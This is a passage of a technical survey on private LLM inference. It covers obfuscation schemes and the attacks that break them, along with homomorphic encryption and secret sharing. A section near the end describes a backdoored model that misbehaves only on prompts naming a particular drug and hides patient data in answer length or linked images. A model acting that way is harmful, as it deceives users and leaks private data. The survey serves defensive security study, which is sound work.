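The researchers who broke these schemes then proposed their own, *Cascade* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025), which divides a prompt's tokens among several servers. Most of a model's computation treats each token separately, so each server can do it for its own tokens alone. Attention compares tokens with one another, so a second group of servers each handles some of the pairs and sends partial results back to the first group, which combines them. The arithmetic is almost unchanged, so the answers do not get worse. The system ran up to 100 times faster than fully cryptographic alternatives and sent less than 1/150 as much data.

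The gaps between a server's tokens protect the rest of the prompt. Suppose a server holds only rows 3, 5 and 10. Row 3 depends on the first three tokens, so the attacker has to guess all three together. Row 5 then requires guessing two more tokens together, and row 10 another five. With Gemma's vocabulary of 256,000, the five-token gap alone allows about 10²⁷ combinations. Thomas and colleagues suggest that gaps of three tokens would be enough to make this attack impractical. They also report that Cascade resists two attacks that train a model to reconstruct text.

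This defence also relies on there being too many combinations for an attacker to try, and that number may again overstate the protection. Three unknown tokens allow about 10¹⁶ combinations, but the paper's own attack needed only about 100 guesses per token when a language model ranked them. If that rate held for three tokens in a row, an attacker would need only about a million guesses. An unusual surname would take more and a stock phrase fewer, so a clinic would want gaps much wider than three tokens.

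Each server in Cascade can also read its own tokens. A server that receives "sertraline" learns that someone asked about sertraline, and the design only makes it harder to find out who asked. If the servers pool their tokens, they have the whole question. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that Cascade lacks the guarantees of cryptographic methods.

### Finding the permutation without guessing

The counting argument also wrongly assumes that an attacker can only find the permutation by trial, as Li, Wang and colleagues showed in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (May 2026). They studied whether a dishonest user could steal the company's weights in systems like PermLLM, where the user's device receives shuffled activations.

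Each query uses a new permutation, but a user can send the same prompt repeatedly. The returned activations then differ only in their order and in tiny random rounding errors from the secure arithmetic. Suppose the first query returns 7.001, 2.000 and 5.002, and the second returns 5.001, 7.002 and 2.001. Matching each number to its nearest counterpart puts both lists in the same order. The user still doesn't know the original order but doesn't need it, because reordering a layer's numbers consistently doesn't change what the model computes. With enough aligned inputs and outputs, the user can recover the weights by solving a set of linear equations.

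The attack worked on two small models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2, with queries estimated to cost under a dollar per model. The stolen copy of GPT-2 was worse than the original at first, with a perplexity of 47.9 compared with 21.1, but a few minutes of further training brought it to 21.2. Li, Wang and colleagues say that the recovered weights become less accurate as models grow, so the result does not yet show that anyone could copy a large commercial model this way.

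*Shuffling is Not Enough* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports a similar weakness in systems where the server computes on encrypted data and the user decrypts shuffled results. For a layer with d inputs, the user can use d + 1 permitted queries to recover a summary of the layer that does not depend on the order of the results.

Neither attack recovers anyone's prompt, but both matter to the clinic because secret weights sometimes help protect prompts. An attacker who extracts the weights gains white-box knowledge, which makes the strongest inversion attacks possible.

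### How 24 permutations become four

KV-Cloak adds more layers of protection than the schemes above. It is meant for services that compute inside an enclave but keep their caches in ordinary memory, which the operator can read, because the caches are too large for the enclave. Luo, Shao and colleagues tested KV-Cloak against their own attacks, which recover prompts from unprotected caches. The reconstructed prompts were no closer to the originals than random text.

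The system stores a cache in blocks, typically of 16 tokens. If V holds the value vectors of one block, with a row for each token, the published code stores

C = SP(VM + A).

M is a secret rotation of the numbers within each row. A adds a marker to one row, which later helps the server undo the scrambling. P shuffles the rows, and S mixes them together. Only P is new for every block, while S, M and A stay the same from one request to the next.

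The security claim relies on P. A block of b rows has b! possible orders, and Luo, Shao and colleagues estimate that trying them all would take an attacker on the order of (b²d + bd²) · b! operations, where d is the width of a row. Even if this were the best attack, the default block would have a small security margin. With b = 16 and d = 128, the estimate is about 2⁶² operations, whereas standard encryption is designed to require at least 2¹²⁸. Larger blocks would greatly raise this estimate.

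In November 2026, Yi, Cheng and colleagues reported in *When Shuffling Fails* that the attacker can avoid nearly all of this work. A block of four tokens has four rows, which can be arranged in 4! = 24 orders. If all the rows differ, each order gives a different result. But if the attacker sends a prompt that repeats one word, all four rows are identical in the first layer, because a value vector there depends only on its own token. Shuffling them then changes nothing. When one row contains the marker, shuffling changes only that row's position. In the table, v is the repeated row and v* is the row with the marker.

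| Block after shuffling | Permutations that produce it |
|---|---|
| v*, v, v, v | 6 |
| v, v*, v, v | 6 |
| v, v, v*, v | 6 |
| v, v, v, v* | 6 |

The system still chooses among 24 permutations, but an observer can distinguish only four results. In a block of 16, about 21 trillion permutations produce only 16 results. For a block of size b, the number of results is b! divided by the number of permutations that leave the marker rows unchanged. Two different marker rows in a block of 16 would still give only 240 results.

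Luo, Shao and colleagues noticed that repeated tokens defeat the shuffle and introduced the marker partly to fix this. The security claim requires b! distinguishable results, but the marker only increased the number from one to b.

S, M and A are the same for every block, so these few results do more harm than they would if each block used fresh secrets. The attacker knows which word the prompt repeated and can compare the results to remove that word from the calculation, which leaves information about the secrets. Once the attacker works out how to reverse the scrambling, the same solution works on other people's blocks.

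### What the attack recovers and what it needs

Yi and colleagues tested the attack on 3,000 real chatbot prompts and eleven models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. From every complete block, they recovered the token multiset, meaning which tokens the block contained and how often each occurred, with no errors in more than 116 million comparisons. The attack also worked on caches from a running server.

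A multiset does not include the order of the tokens. The researchers used a language model to arrange them, and it put only 29% of the tokens in the right position and got one prompt out of 602 completely right. The arranged texts scored 0.95 out of 1 on a measure of similarity in meaning, but random arrangements of the same tokens scored 0.82, because much of the content is clear from the words in any order. The first 16 tokens of the nurse's question would include the pieces of "Marta Lindqvist" and "sertraline", and an operator who saw them together could work out most of the question's content.

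In another test, the attacker knew the wording around a secret value and had a list of 100 candidates for it. The values included passwords, card numbers, medical record numbers and names. Across 100 artificial requests, the attack picked the right candidate 97.5% of the time on average, with five ties where two candidates consisted of the same tokens. The right value was always among the top five. An operator who knew how the clinic phrased its questions and had a list of its patients would be in a similar position.

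To carry out the attack, an attacker must have the public model's weights, be able to submit chosen prompts, and be able to read the protected cache blocks from both those prompts and the victim's. Both sets of blocks must be protected with the same secrets. A cloud operator with an account on its own service could meet these conditions, but an outsider who only sends prompts could not. Yi and colleagues did not measure how often real services share secrets between customers, but the code they tested creates its secrets on first use and then keeps them. KV-Cloak's developers acknowledged the vulnerability on November 17, 2026.

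The same collapse appeared in PermLLM and in a scheme that only shuffles token order. Yi and colleagues did not develop full attacks on either, which would require a separate method for recovering each design's secrets.

### Replies from the designers' side

**Refreshing the secrets.** Changing S, M and A after the attacker had worked them out reduced recovery from 100% to 0.4%, but recovery returned to 100% once the attacker worked out the new secrets. Refreshing therefore helps only if attacker and victim never share a set of secrets, for example because every request gets its own. Using new secrets for every request would slow KV-Cloak, which is fast partly because the service builds M into the model's weights in advance. The service would have to rebuild those weights for each request.

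While testing this reply, Yi and colleagues found a problem with the claim of unchanged outputs. They checked whether a model continued the same way from a restored cache as from an unprotected one. At 32-bit precision, every check failed on blocks that mixed text with padding, but 99% of the others passed. At the 16-bit precision that many services use, only 1% passed, with old or new secrets. Rounding may be the cause, because the marker's values are several times larger than the cache's own, and 16-bit arithmetic loses precision when it combines small numbers with large ones. Luo, Shao and colleagues had found no loss of accuracy on standard tests, so a service would need to test its own configuration.

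Fresh secrets would still leave some properties of the data visible. In a separate test, Yi and colleagues rotated both the rows and the columns of a block and rescaled its rows. They then tried to pick out the original from 100 candidates using only the eigenvalues of VVᵀ, without recovering any secret. Rotations do not change these eigenvalues, although the rescaling blurs them. They picked the right candidate for 43% of the blocks on one model and 67% on another, compared with 1% expected from guessing.

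GELO, short for "good-enough LLM obfuscation", draws a new secret mixing matrix B for every batch. Here A stands for the batch's activations. The server receives BA and multiplies it by its ordinary weights W to get (BA)W = B(AW), which a trusted component can unmix. Learning about one batch's matrix doesn't help an attacker with the next, so the attack on KV-Cloak would not carry over. Yi and colleagues note that GELO's designers identify two remaining leaks, from repeated tokens and from inner products. If B is a rotation, for instance, then (BA)ᵀ(BA) = AᵀA, so the server can compute AᵀA for any prompt it suspects and check whether it matches.

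Linear algebra suggests another test: checking whether a guessed row is a combination of the rows the server receives. Suppose the two rows of a batch are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1), and the server receives their sum, (1, 1, 3), and their difference, (1, −1, 1). The correct guess (1, 0, 2) is half the sum of the received rows, but no combination of them gives a wrong guess such as (1, 0, 5). The test works for any invertible mixing, as long as the batch has fewer rows than each row has numbers, as in the nurse's question. An attacker who knows the model could therefore check guesses one token at a time, unless the scheme adds enough other material to the batch to prevent this.

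*Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (2026) changes the data and the model together, as the word "covariant" suggests. It cites *Hidden No More* and a study of whether language models can crack substitution ciphers, both of which concern relevant threats. If a scheme always turns the same token into the same secret code, common tokens have common codes, and the codes for words that often appear together also often appear together. Yi and colleagues cite an attack from September 2026 that exploits such patterns to reconstruct text from obfuscated embeddings. A convincing evaluation of covariant obfuscation would have to let the attacker collect a large amount of scrambled text, since such an attack can learn little from a few short prompts.

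**Encrypting the stored cache.** Yi and colleagues propose replacing obfuscation with authenticated encryption, which already protects network links. Their system, VeilKV, encrypts each cache with AES and ties it to its owner, request and key version. Requests that start with the same public text, such as an application's standard instructions, can share the cache for that text, while the cache for each request's private text stays separate. VeilKV restored every cache exactly and rejected all 493,640 attempts to alter a cache or use one under the wrong identity.

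It is slower than KV-Cloak because the data must travel from the graphics card to the main processor for encryption. On Llama-3.1-8B, with prompts of up to 767 tokens, the median times were as follows.

| Operation | KV-Cloak | VeilKV, shortest prompts | VeilKV, longest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the cache | 32–33 ms | 103 ms | 555 ms |
| Restoring the cache | 50–52 ms | 37 ms | 494 ms |

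A delay of around half a second each way may be acceptable when a conversation pauses and resumes later, but not if the service moves the cache at every step. VeilKV also protects the cache only in storage because, as with an encrypted link, the machine that uses the data must first decrypt it. It would therefore protect the clinic's data from someone who copies a storage pool, but not from a server that reads the data during its own computation.

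### What would justify trusting a new scheme

Cryptographers have a standard test that none of the broken schemes would pass. The attacker first has the system protect any prompts they like and studies the results. They then choose two new prompts of equal length, such as "Marta takes sertraline" and "Marta takes ibuprofen" (if the drug names have the same number of tokens). The client protects one of the two at random, and the attacker has to say which. The scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can guess noticeably better than chance. Shuffling the numbers within a row fails because the attacker can sort them and compare them with the sorted numbers for each prompt. Rotating a row fails because rotation preserves the row's norm, which reveals the prompt it came from. KV-Cloak fails because the attacker can learn its secrets from the earlier prompts.

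The best evidence for a new scheme would be a proof that it passes this test, based on an assumption that cryptographers have studied for years. The proof would have to cover the system as deployed, including how often it changes its secrets, how it rounds numbers, and anything it adds to help the client undo the scrambling, such as KV-Cloak's marker.

Without a proof, the designers should at least list what the scrambling leaves unchanged, such as sorted values, lengths, inner products and repetitions, and measure how well an attacker can use each to check a guess. The tests should include prompts nobody would normally write, such as a single word repeated hundreds of times. They should also measure speed, accuracy and security with the same settings, since a scheme may be fast only with reused secrets and secure only with fresh ones.

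Outside researchers also need the code and enough time. About a year passed before *Hidden No More* refuted PermLLM's argument. KV-Cloak passed review for a leading security conference, and its developers learned of the flaw about nine months after the conference. A designer can often block a published attack with a small change, but Yi and colleagues point out that a modified design isn't shown to be secure just because one attack fails on it.

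## Computing on encrypted data

Encrypting a network link or a stored cache protects data only until a server has to compute with it. With homomorphic encryption, the server computes on the encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted result, which only the client has the key to decrypt. Unlike secret permutations and rotations, this method has a security proof based on a well-studied assumption. But processing a prompt takes about three thousand times as long as it does without encryption on the same graphics card.

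### What the encryption guarantees

The two-prompt test described at the end of the previous section defines semantic security. If b is the prompt that the client chose to encrypt and b′ is the attacker's guess, the scheme is semantically secure if

|P(b′ = b) − 1/2|

is negligible for every attacker with realistic computing power. The encrypted prompt, or ciphertext, then gives the attacker no useful information about the prompt except its length.

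Encryption has to be random to pass this test. Otherwise, a server could encrypt every word in the vocabulary and look for a match, just as the attacks on activations do. A toy scheme shows how the randomness works. The client has a secret key, s = 7, and keeps only the last three digits of every result, which means that it calculates modulo 1,000. To encrypt 2.5, it writes the value as 250, picks a random number a = 123 and adds a small error of 1:

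b = 250 + 1 − 123 × 7 = −610, which is 390 modulo 1,000.

The ciphertext is (390, 123). To decrypt it, the client calculates 390 + 123 × 7 = 1,251, keeps 251 and reads it as 2.51. If the client encrypts 2.5 again with a = 456, it gets (59, 456), which has no visible connection to the first ciphertext.

The server can compute on these pairs without the key. Multiplying both numbers by 3 gives (170, 369), which the client decrypts to 753, or 7.53. The correct answer is 7.5, so the error has tripled along with the value.

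An attacker could break the toy scheme by trying all 1,000 keys. CKKS, the scheme behind most of the systems in this section, uses polynomials with tens of thousands of coefficients in place of single numbers. To find the key, an attacker would have to solve thousands of equations, each off by a small, unknown amount. Cryptographers call this problem ring learning with errors and know of no efficient way to solve it. Developers usually choose parameters for 128-bit security, so that the best known attack would take about 2¹²⁸ operations.

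Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *EncFormer*, define a homomorphic scheme by four procedures. One generates a public key, a secret key and evaluation keys, which the server needs for some operations. The others encrypt a value, decrypt it and evaluate a function f on ciphertexts. They must satisfy

Dec(Eval(f, Enc(x))) = f(x) + ε.

Exact schemes have no error ε. CKKS allows a small one, which language models can usually tolerate.

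A server that knows the model can check its guesses against a scrambled activation, but not against a ciphertext. In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, Kanpak and Unat (2026) show that everything their server receives or computes is indistinguishable from encryptions of zero, even though the server has the model's weights. Servers also gain nothing by pooling their data, because none has the secret key. The proof also assumes circular security, meaning that the client can safely publish an encryption of its secret key under that same key.

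### From the tablet to the server and back

*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Themis, a system that runs all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B on encrypted data. The client splits the prompt into tokens, looks up their embeddings and encrypts the result. A CKKS ciphertext holds many numbers in separate slots, and each operation acts on all the slots at once. A ciphertext with 65,536 coefficients has 32,768 slots, so the 81,920 numbers in the embeddings of the nurse's 20-token question need three ciphertexts.

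The server has the weights in readable form and multiplies the encrypted activations by them. It cannot pick out a single slot, but it can shift all the numbers along by the same distance. Take the activation (2, 5) and the weights with rows (1, 3) and (4, 2) from the previous section. Multiplying slot by slot, written ⊙, the server calculates

(2, 5) ⊙ (1, 2) + (5, 2) ⊙ (4, 3) = (22, 16).

The pair (5, 2) is the encrypted activation shifted by one slot, and the other two pairs are the diagonals of the weight matrix. The result is the same as before, but the server computes it without access to the values 2 and 5.

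The arrangement of numbers in the slots greatly affects speed. Fan and colleagues first adapted the layout of THOR, an earlier system for the much smaller model BERT-Base. In one layer of Llama-3-8B, converting the weights to the layout's required format took 28 of the 44 seconds spent on matrix multiplication. Themis reuses each converted weight for several ciphertexts, which helped cut the time for the whole model from 1,651.9 to 366.4 seconds.

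Each multiplication uses up one of a ciphertext's limited levels. When none are left, the server has to refresh the ciphertext by bootstrapping, which in effect decrypts it inside the encryption. The server does this with an encrypted copy of the secret key, so the data stays encrypted throughout. In the system of Kanpak and Unat, a refreshed ciphertext has 13 usable levels, which a deep model soon uses up. In *Cerium*, Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025) count 5,890 bootstraps for a 128-token prompt in Llama-3-8B. They measured 14.5 milliseconds for one bootstrap on a B200, a data-centre graphics card. At that rate, the bootstraps would take 85 seconds.

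After the last layer, the server sends back an encrypted score for each token in the vocabulary. The tablet decrypts the scores and picks the first token of the answer.

### Replacing a function with a polynomial

CKKS can only add, multiply and shift, so the server has to replace every other function with a polynomial or a series of such steps. One of these functions in Llama models is SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e⁻ˣ). Between −2 and 2, a quadratic is a fairly good substitute:

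p(x) = 0.025 + 0.5x + 0.19x².

| x | SiLU(x) | p(x) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.238 | −0.215 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.715 |
| 2 | 1.762 | 1.785 |
| 8 | 7.997 | 16.185 |
| −8 | −0.003 | 8.185 |

The error stays below 0.026 inside the interval, but outside it the polynomial is useless. The server needs a degree-10 polynomial to keep the error that small between −8 and 8, and a degree-24 polynomial between −20 and 20. Real systems need more accuracy than this. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses a degree-59 polynomial as its point of comparison for the widest of these intervals.

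A few activations in a language model are far larger than the rest, and these outliers slow down the encrypted computation. The server cannot see which slots contain them, so it has to apply the high-degree polynomial they require to every slot. When Yu and colleagues tested a standard method on an ordinary processor, it took 149 seconds to compute softmax for inputs between −16 and 16, and 234 seconds for inputs between −32 and 32. Large activations also make bootstrapping less precise, according to *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, slides by Park, Park and colleagues on their encrypted version of Llama-2-7B.

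*Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026), the paper on that system, combines two ways to reduce outliers. Some of the largest values come from special tokens at the start of the input, so the server puts a fixed public prefix there and computes its keys and values in advance, without encryption. Other outliers recur in the same few positions of the activation vector. Rotating the vector spreads them over many positions, and the server can build the rotation into the weights beforehand. The rotation is public and serves only to keep the numbers small.

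Softmax takes several steps because it needs exponentials, a sum and a division. Themis divides the scores by a power of two so that the exponential needs only a short interval, then restores the original scale with the identity

softmax(2x)ᵢ = softmax(x)ᵢ² / Σⱼ softmax(x)ⱼ².

For example, softmax(1, 0) is about (0.731, 0.269). Squaring both numbers and dividing by the sum of the squares gives (0.881, 0.119), which is softmax(2, 0). A wider range of scores needs more of these doubling rounds, and each round uses more levels.

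Fan and colleagues chose the interval for each function by measuring its inputs on sample text and widening the observed range by a factor of 1.2. They also allowed larger errors where they did little harm, which cut the average degree of the SiLU polynomials from 64 to 23. When they ran the polynomials without encryption, perplexity rose only from 12.67 to 12.79. They give less evidence for the encrypted model. One 128-token prompt produced the expected next token in all three runs, but the paper has a placeholder where the encrypted perplexity should be.

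An unusual prompt could push a value outside its interval and produce an error like the one in the last row of the table. The server could not detect this error because it receives only ciphertexts. Before relying on such a system for medical questions, a clinic would want to test it on its own notes, including those with rare drug names and long numbers.

### The cost of reading a prompt

Inference has two phases that require very different amounts of computation. In the first, called prefill, the model processes the whole prompt and produces the scores for one token. The table shows prefill times for Llama-3-8B with 128 encrypted tokens.

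| System | Graphics card | One card | Eight cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| THOR's layout, adapted to Llama | H100 | 1,651.9 s | – |
| Themis | H100 | 366.4 s | – |
| Cerium | H100 | 370 s | 62 s |
| Cerium | B200 | 241 s | 43 s |
| TurboFHE | H100 | 94.5 s | 25.3 s |
| TurboFHE | RTX PRO 6000 | 85.3 s | 21.6 s |
| No encryption | H100 | 0.03 s | – |

The fastest system is *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a compiler that decides how to divide the encrypted computation among the available cards. For this test, the researchers reimplemented Sylph, a design from the group that built the Llama-2 system above, and added two public tokens at the start of the prompt. Eight cards are only about four times as fast as one, because many steps must wait for earlier ones and the cards spend time exchanging data.

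The Themis figure may also reflect weaker encryption. For a given number of coefficients, a larger modulus (the counterpart of 1,000 in the toy scheme) makes the key easier to find. Jayashankar and colleagues keep their total modulus below 1,782 bits to reach 128-bit security with 65,536 coefficients. For the same number of coefficients, the parameters listed by Fan and colleagues give a total modulus of about 2,240 bits, so Themis probably provides less than 128-bit security.

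Prefill times have fallen quickly. THOR took 602 seconds to run BERT-Base on one A100, an older data-centre card, and TurboFHE runs the same encrypted program on the same type of card in 24.6 seconds. Memory is still a serious obstacle. Jayashankar and colleagues calculate that the weights of Llama-3-8B would take up 112 terabytes in the format encrypted computation needs. Their compression method reduces this to 982 gigabytes, which is still far more memory than a clinic's local server has, so in practice this work has to run in a data centre.

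Encrypting only part of the input makes longer prompts practical. Park and colleagues processed 4,096 tokens, with only the last 128 encrypted, in 85 seconds on eight RTX 4090 cards. The private tokens have to come last because any tokens after them would depend on them and need encryption too. The clinic could send a public drug guideline unencrypted, followed by its encrypted question. But if the guideline is about antidepressants, it reveals the subject of the question to the server.

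### The cost of each further token

After prefill, the model generates the answer one token at a time. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) speeds this up by keeping the KV cache encrypted. Adding up the times of the separate steps, the paper calculates 1.61 minutes per token for Llama-3-8B on one A100, with a 64-token prompt and a total length of 512 tokens. The cache takes about 17 gigabytes per 1,024 tokens, but an intruder who copies it gets only ciphertexts.

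The ROSETTA paper reports a much higher time for Cachemir, 8.16 minutes per token for its own reimplementation on an A100, also at a length of 512. Both papers report about 4.25 hours per token on an ordinary processor, so they differ in how much the graphics card helps. ROSETTA itself takes 5.18 minutes per token. For functions such as 1/x, it switches to a second encryption scheme that can look up the result in a table instead of evaluating a long series of multiplications.

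At these speeds, a 100-token answer would take between 2.7 and 13.6 hours. The nurse could instead ask for a one-word answer, which needs little more than prefill and could arrive in under two minutes. But she would get no explanation, and a model of this size may not be reliable enough to give a yes or no about drug safety.

In most of these systems, the client has to take part in generating every token. It decrypts the scores, picks a token, encrypts that token's embedding and sends it back. Kanpak and Unat calculate that generating 16 tokens this way with GPT-2 small, a model with about 124 million parameters, would keep the client online for 4.72 hours. Their system, AR-HE, lets the client disconnect after sending the prompt.

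AR-HE chooses each token under encryption. The server computes an encrypted vector that has a 1 at the position of the highest-scoring token and 0 everywhere else. It multiplies this vector by the embedding table, which leaves only the chosen token's embedding, and adds the result to the encrypted text. The server processes every token in the vocabulary, so it does not learn which one it chose. With GPT-2 small on one H100, AR-HE takes 4,630 seconds to process the prompt and then 544 seconds per token. Letting the client choose the tokens would reduce the server's time by only 2.2%.

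Approximation errors can change which token the model picks when two tokens have nearly equal scores. In a test with a small character-level model and prompts of 40 to 52 tokens, AR-HE's output differed from the unencrypted model's only at a prompt length of 48 tokens.

### Sending ciphertexts over a slow link

Ciphertexts are much larger than the activations they protect. Zhu and colleagues explain that their size depends on the number of coefficients and the levels that remain. With Cachemir's parameters, a ciphertext with 13 usable levels consists of two polynomials, each with 65,536 coefficients of 586 bits, for a total of 9.6 MB. The table shows upload times calculated from these parameters over a 20-megabit-per-second link.

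| What the clinic sends | Size | Upload time |
|---|---|---|
| 20-token question, unencrypted activation | 0.16 MB | 0.07 s |
| 20-token question, encrypted | 29 MB | 12 s |
| 128-token prompt, encrypted | 154 MB | 61 s |
| Evaluation keys | 10–50 GB | 1.1–5.6 hours |

Uploading a 128-token prompt could therefore take longer than processing it on eight fast cards. The client can shrink the upload by sending ciphertexts with no levels left, which are less than 1 MB each. The 20-token question then uploads in about one second, but the server has to bootstrap the ciphertexts before it can start computing.

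The evaluation keys are the largest item, at 10 to 50 GB, a range that Jayashankar and colleagues describe as typical of machine-learning programs. A client needs to send its keys only once for all its prompts, so the clinic could upload them overnight. The server has to store a separate set for every client that has its own secret key.

### What the server can still observe

Semantic security does not hide the length of the data. Fan and colleagues treat the number of tokens in the prompt as public, and Jayashankar and colleagues also treat the number of generated tokens and the choice of model as public. If the clinic always uses a model trained for psychiatry, the server can guess the subject of its questions.

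The client can hide the length of a prompt by padding it to a standard size, such as 128 tokens. This adds little overhead if the server's program is built for that size anyway.

In AR-HE, the sequence of operations depends only on public values such as the prompt's length, so the computation takes as long for a question about sertraline as for one about ibuprofen. But the length of the answer can still leak. If the client picks the tokens, the server can count how many the client requests before stopping. Even someone who sees only the total time may be able to estimate this number. In tests of unencrypted models, *Time Will Tell* (2024) reports a correlation between generation time and token count of at least 0.987 on a local machine, but only 0.370 for GPT-4o over the internet.

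The length alone may reveal the answer. "Yes" takes one token, while a warning about bleeding might take 60, so an observer who guessed the question could tell which reply the nurse received. To prevent this, the client can request the same number of tokens every time and discard any after the end of the answer. Padding a 20-token answer to 100 tokens would take another two hours at Cachemir's speed.

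Encryption also does not hide who sends a request or when. If the clinic sends one prompt during each appointment, the server's operator can work out how busy the clinic is. Someone who also knows the appointment times could match a prompt to a patient, but could not read the prompt.

### What a malicious server can do

The proofs above show that the prompt stays secret from a server that follows the protocol. They do not show that the results are correct, as Jayashankar and colleagues state. The server can change an encrypted value by a chosen amount without knowing the value. In the toy scheme, adding 300 to the first number of (390, 123) gives (690, 123), which the client decrypts to 5.51 instead of 2.51. In the clinic, the server could add a large number to the encrypted score for "Yes", and the nurse would read on the tablet that the two drugs are safe together, even if they are not.

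To check for cheating by the server, the clinic can mix in questions with known answers. The server cannot tell these from real questions of the same length, so the clinic will probably catch it if it cheats often, but rare cheating is harder to detect. A cryptographic proof of correct computation would be a stronger check, but producing one for a large language model adds a lot more computation.

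A server can also exploit what the client does after decryption. Suppose the server runs an encrypted computation that returns nonsense if the prompt mentions sertraline and a normal answer otherwise. The server cannot read the result, but if the tablet automatically resends the prompt after a nonsensical answer, the server learns that the prompt mentioned sertraline. Semantic security doesn't rule this out, because the attacker in its definition never sees how the client reacts to decrypted results.

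The most serious risk arises when the server receives the decrypted numbers themselves. Li and Micciancio showed in 2021 that these can reveal a CKKS secret key, even to a server that follows the protocol. The toy scheme shows how. The server has the ciphertext (390, 123), and the client tells it that the result is 2.51, or 251. The server subtracts:

251 − 390 = −139, which is 861 modulo 1,000.

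This must equal 123 × s modulo 1,000, and the only solution is s = 7. The attack works because the decrypted value still contains the error. An exact scheme would remove the error and report 250, so the server would get 860 and compute the wrong key. In real CKKS, the server solves similar equations for polynomials. Once the server has the key, it can read every prompt it has stored that the client encrypted with that key.

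The simplest remedy is never to return decrypted values. AR-HE meets this condition because the client sends nothing after the prompt. In systems where the client picks each token, it sends back a fresh encryption of that token's embedding, not the scores. The danger comes from added features, such as an error report that includes the decrypted scores.

A client that has to share a result can first add fresh random noise, a method called noise flooding. If it added 7 to the value above and reported 258, the server would calculate s = 316. An attacker could try every small noise value in the toy scheme, but a real result has noise in tens of thousands of coefficients. The noise must be large enough to hide the largest error the computation could produce, and it makes the shared result less precise.

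### A tampered model that runs on encrypted prompts

The server might run a tampered model, such as the one in *TrojanStego*, on the clinic's encrypted question. Everything the model computes from the question is also encrypted, so neither the server's operator nor the attacker learns anything from the computation itself.

The answer may still be wrong, and the client's test questions may not reveal this, because the attacker can train the model to misbehave only when a prompt mentions a particular drug. Encryption makes such tampering harder to notice, since an honest operator cannot read the prompts or answers.

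Data hidden in the model's answer can still leave the tablet after decryption. The nurse may paste the answer into an email, or the tablet may automatically load an image linked in the answer, and the request for that image can carry the patient's name to the attacker's website. The tablet should therefore display answers as plain text and treat them like text from an unknown sender.

The length of the answer can also leak data, without relying on the nurse. An attacker who controls both the server and the model could train the model to stop after a different number of tokens for each patient. With 256 possible lengths, one answer can carry eight bits, enough to identify any one of 200 patients. This is an inference from the server's ability to count tokens, and none of these papers tested it. Fixing the number of tokens closes this channel. AR-HE does so before the run begins, so a tampered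 model cannot change the number.

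## Splitting data among parties that must not collude

With homomorphic encryption, one server computes on data that only the client can decrypt. Secret sharing instead uses several servers and needs no key. The client splits every number into random-looking pieces, called shares, and sends each server a different one. The servers then compute the answer together, a technique called secure multi-party computation. It can be much faster than homomorphic encryption, but anyone who obtains all the shares can add them up to read the data.

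### One number in two shares

Suppose an activation contains the number 7 and the client calculates modulo 16, keeping only the remainder after division by 16. The client picks a random number from 0 to 15, say 12, and sends it to server A. It sends server B the difference, 7 − 12 = −5, which is 11 modulo 16. The two shares add up to 23, which is 7 modulo 16.

Server A learns nothing about the secret from the 12, because the client chose that number without regard to the secret, and every possible secret fits exactly one value of B's share. If the secret were 3, B would hold 7, and if it were 10, B would hold 14. B's 11 reveals nothing either, because subtracting a random number from 7 gives every result with equal probability. Neither more computing power nor knowledge of the model's weights helps an attacker who has only one share, because that share is consistent with every guess about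 the prompt.

Real systems use a much larger modulus and store fractions as scaled whole numbers. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) calculates modulo 2⁶⁴ and reserves 18 bits for the fraction, so it stores 2.5 as 2.5 × 2¹⁸ = 655,360.

### Adding and multiplying shares

Let a second secret be 5, with shares 9 and 12. To add it to the 7, server A adds its own shares and gets 12 + 9 = 21, or 5 modulo 16. Server B gets 11 + 12 = 23, or 7. Their results add up to 12, the right answer, and they exchanged no messages. The servers can also multiply a secret by a public number without exchanging messages, so with an open model, each can multiply its shares by the weights on its own.

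Multiplying two secrets is harder, and attention does this whenever it compares a query with a key. The product contains terms such as 12 × 12, which combine one server's share with the other's. The usual solution is a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers a and b and their product c. A dealer prepares the triple and shares it between the servers in advance. To multiply x and y, the servers publish x − a and y − b. Zhu and colleagues use the identity

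xy = c + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b).

Each server applies this formula to its own shares, and only server A adds the last term. The table shows the calculation for 7 × 5 = 35, which is 3 modulo 16.

| Value | Server A | Server B | Sum modulo 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 12 | 11 | 7 |
| y | 9 | 12 | 5 |
| a | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| b | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| c = ab | 7 | 11 | 2 |
| x − a, published | 2 | 2 | 4 |
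| y − b, published | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| xy | 13 | 6 | 3 |

Server A's last entry, for example, is 7 + 4 × 1 + 15 × 10 + 4 × 15 = 221, or 13 modulo 16. Nobody can learn anything about x and y from the published 4 and 15, because a and b are random and secret. The servers must use each triple only once, because if they used the same a for another secret x′, anyone could subtract the two published numbers and learn x − x′.

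### How this differs from splitting a model by layers

Layer chains and secret sharing both spread one inference over several machines, but each server in a layer chain receives complete activations. Qu and colleagues recovered 88% of a prompt's tokens from activations that had passed through 60 layers. With secret sharing, every server takes part in every layer but sees only random-looking numbers. An extra server in a layer chain is another machine that can read the prompt, whereas in a scheme that requires every share, it is another machine that an attacker has to compromise. PermLLM and Cascade, described earlier, give up part of secret sharing's protection for speed.

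Secret sharing does not reduce the memory each machine needs, because each server has to run the whole model on its shares. Reducing that memory was the main reason for sharing inference. For a 7-billion-parameter model, Dong, Lu and colleagues used three servers with a terabyte of memory each. Phones can therefore act as clients, but hardly as servers. If a server drops out, the inference stops, because the others cannot finish without its shares.

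### Why softmax and activation functions take so long

Each server can add shares and multiply them by public weights on its own, but a comparison depends on all the shares together. For instance, whether a secret is below 8 depends on whether the shares add up to more than 16, which neither server can tell from its own share. Working this out one bit at a time takes many rounds of messages.

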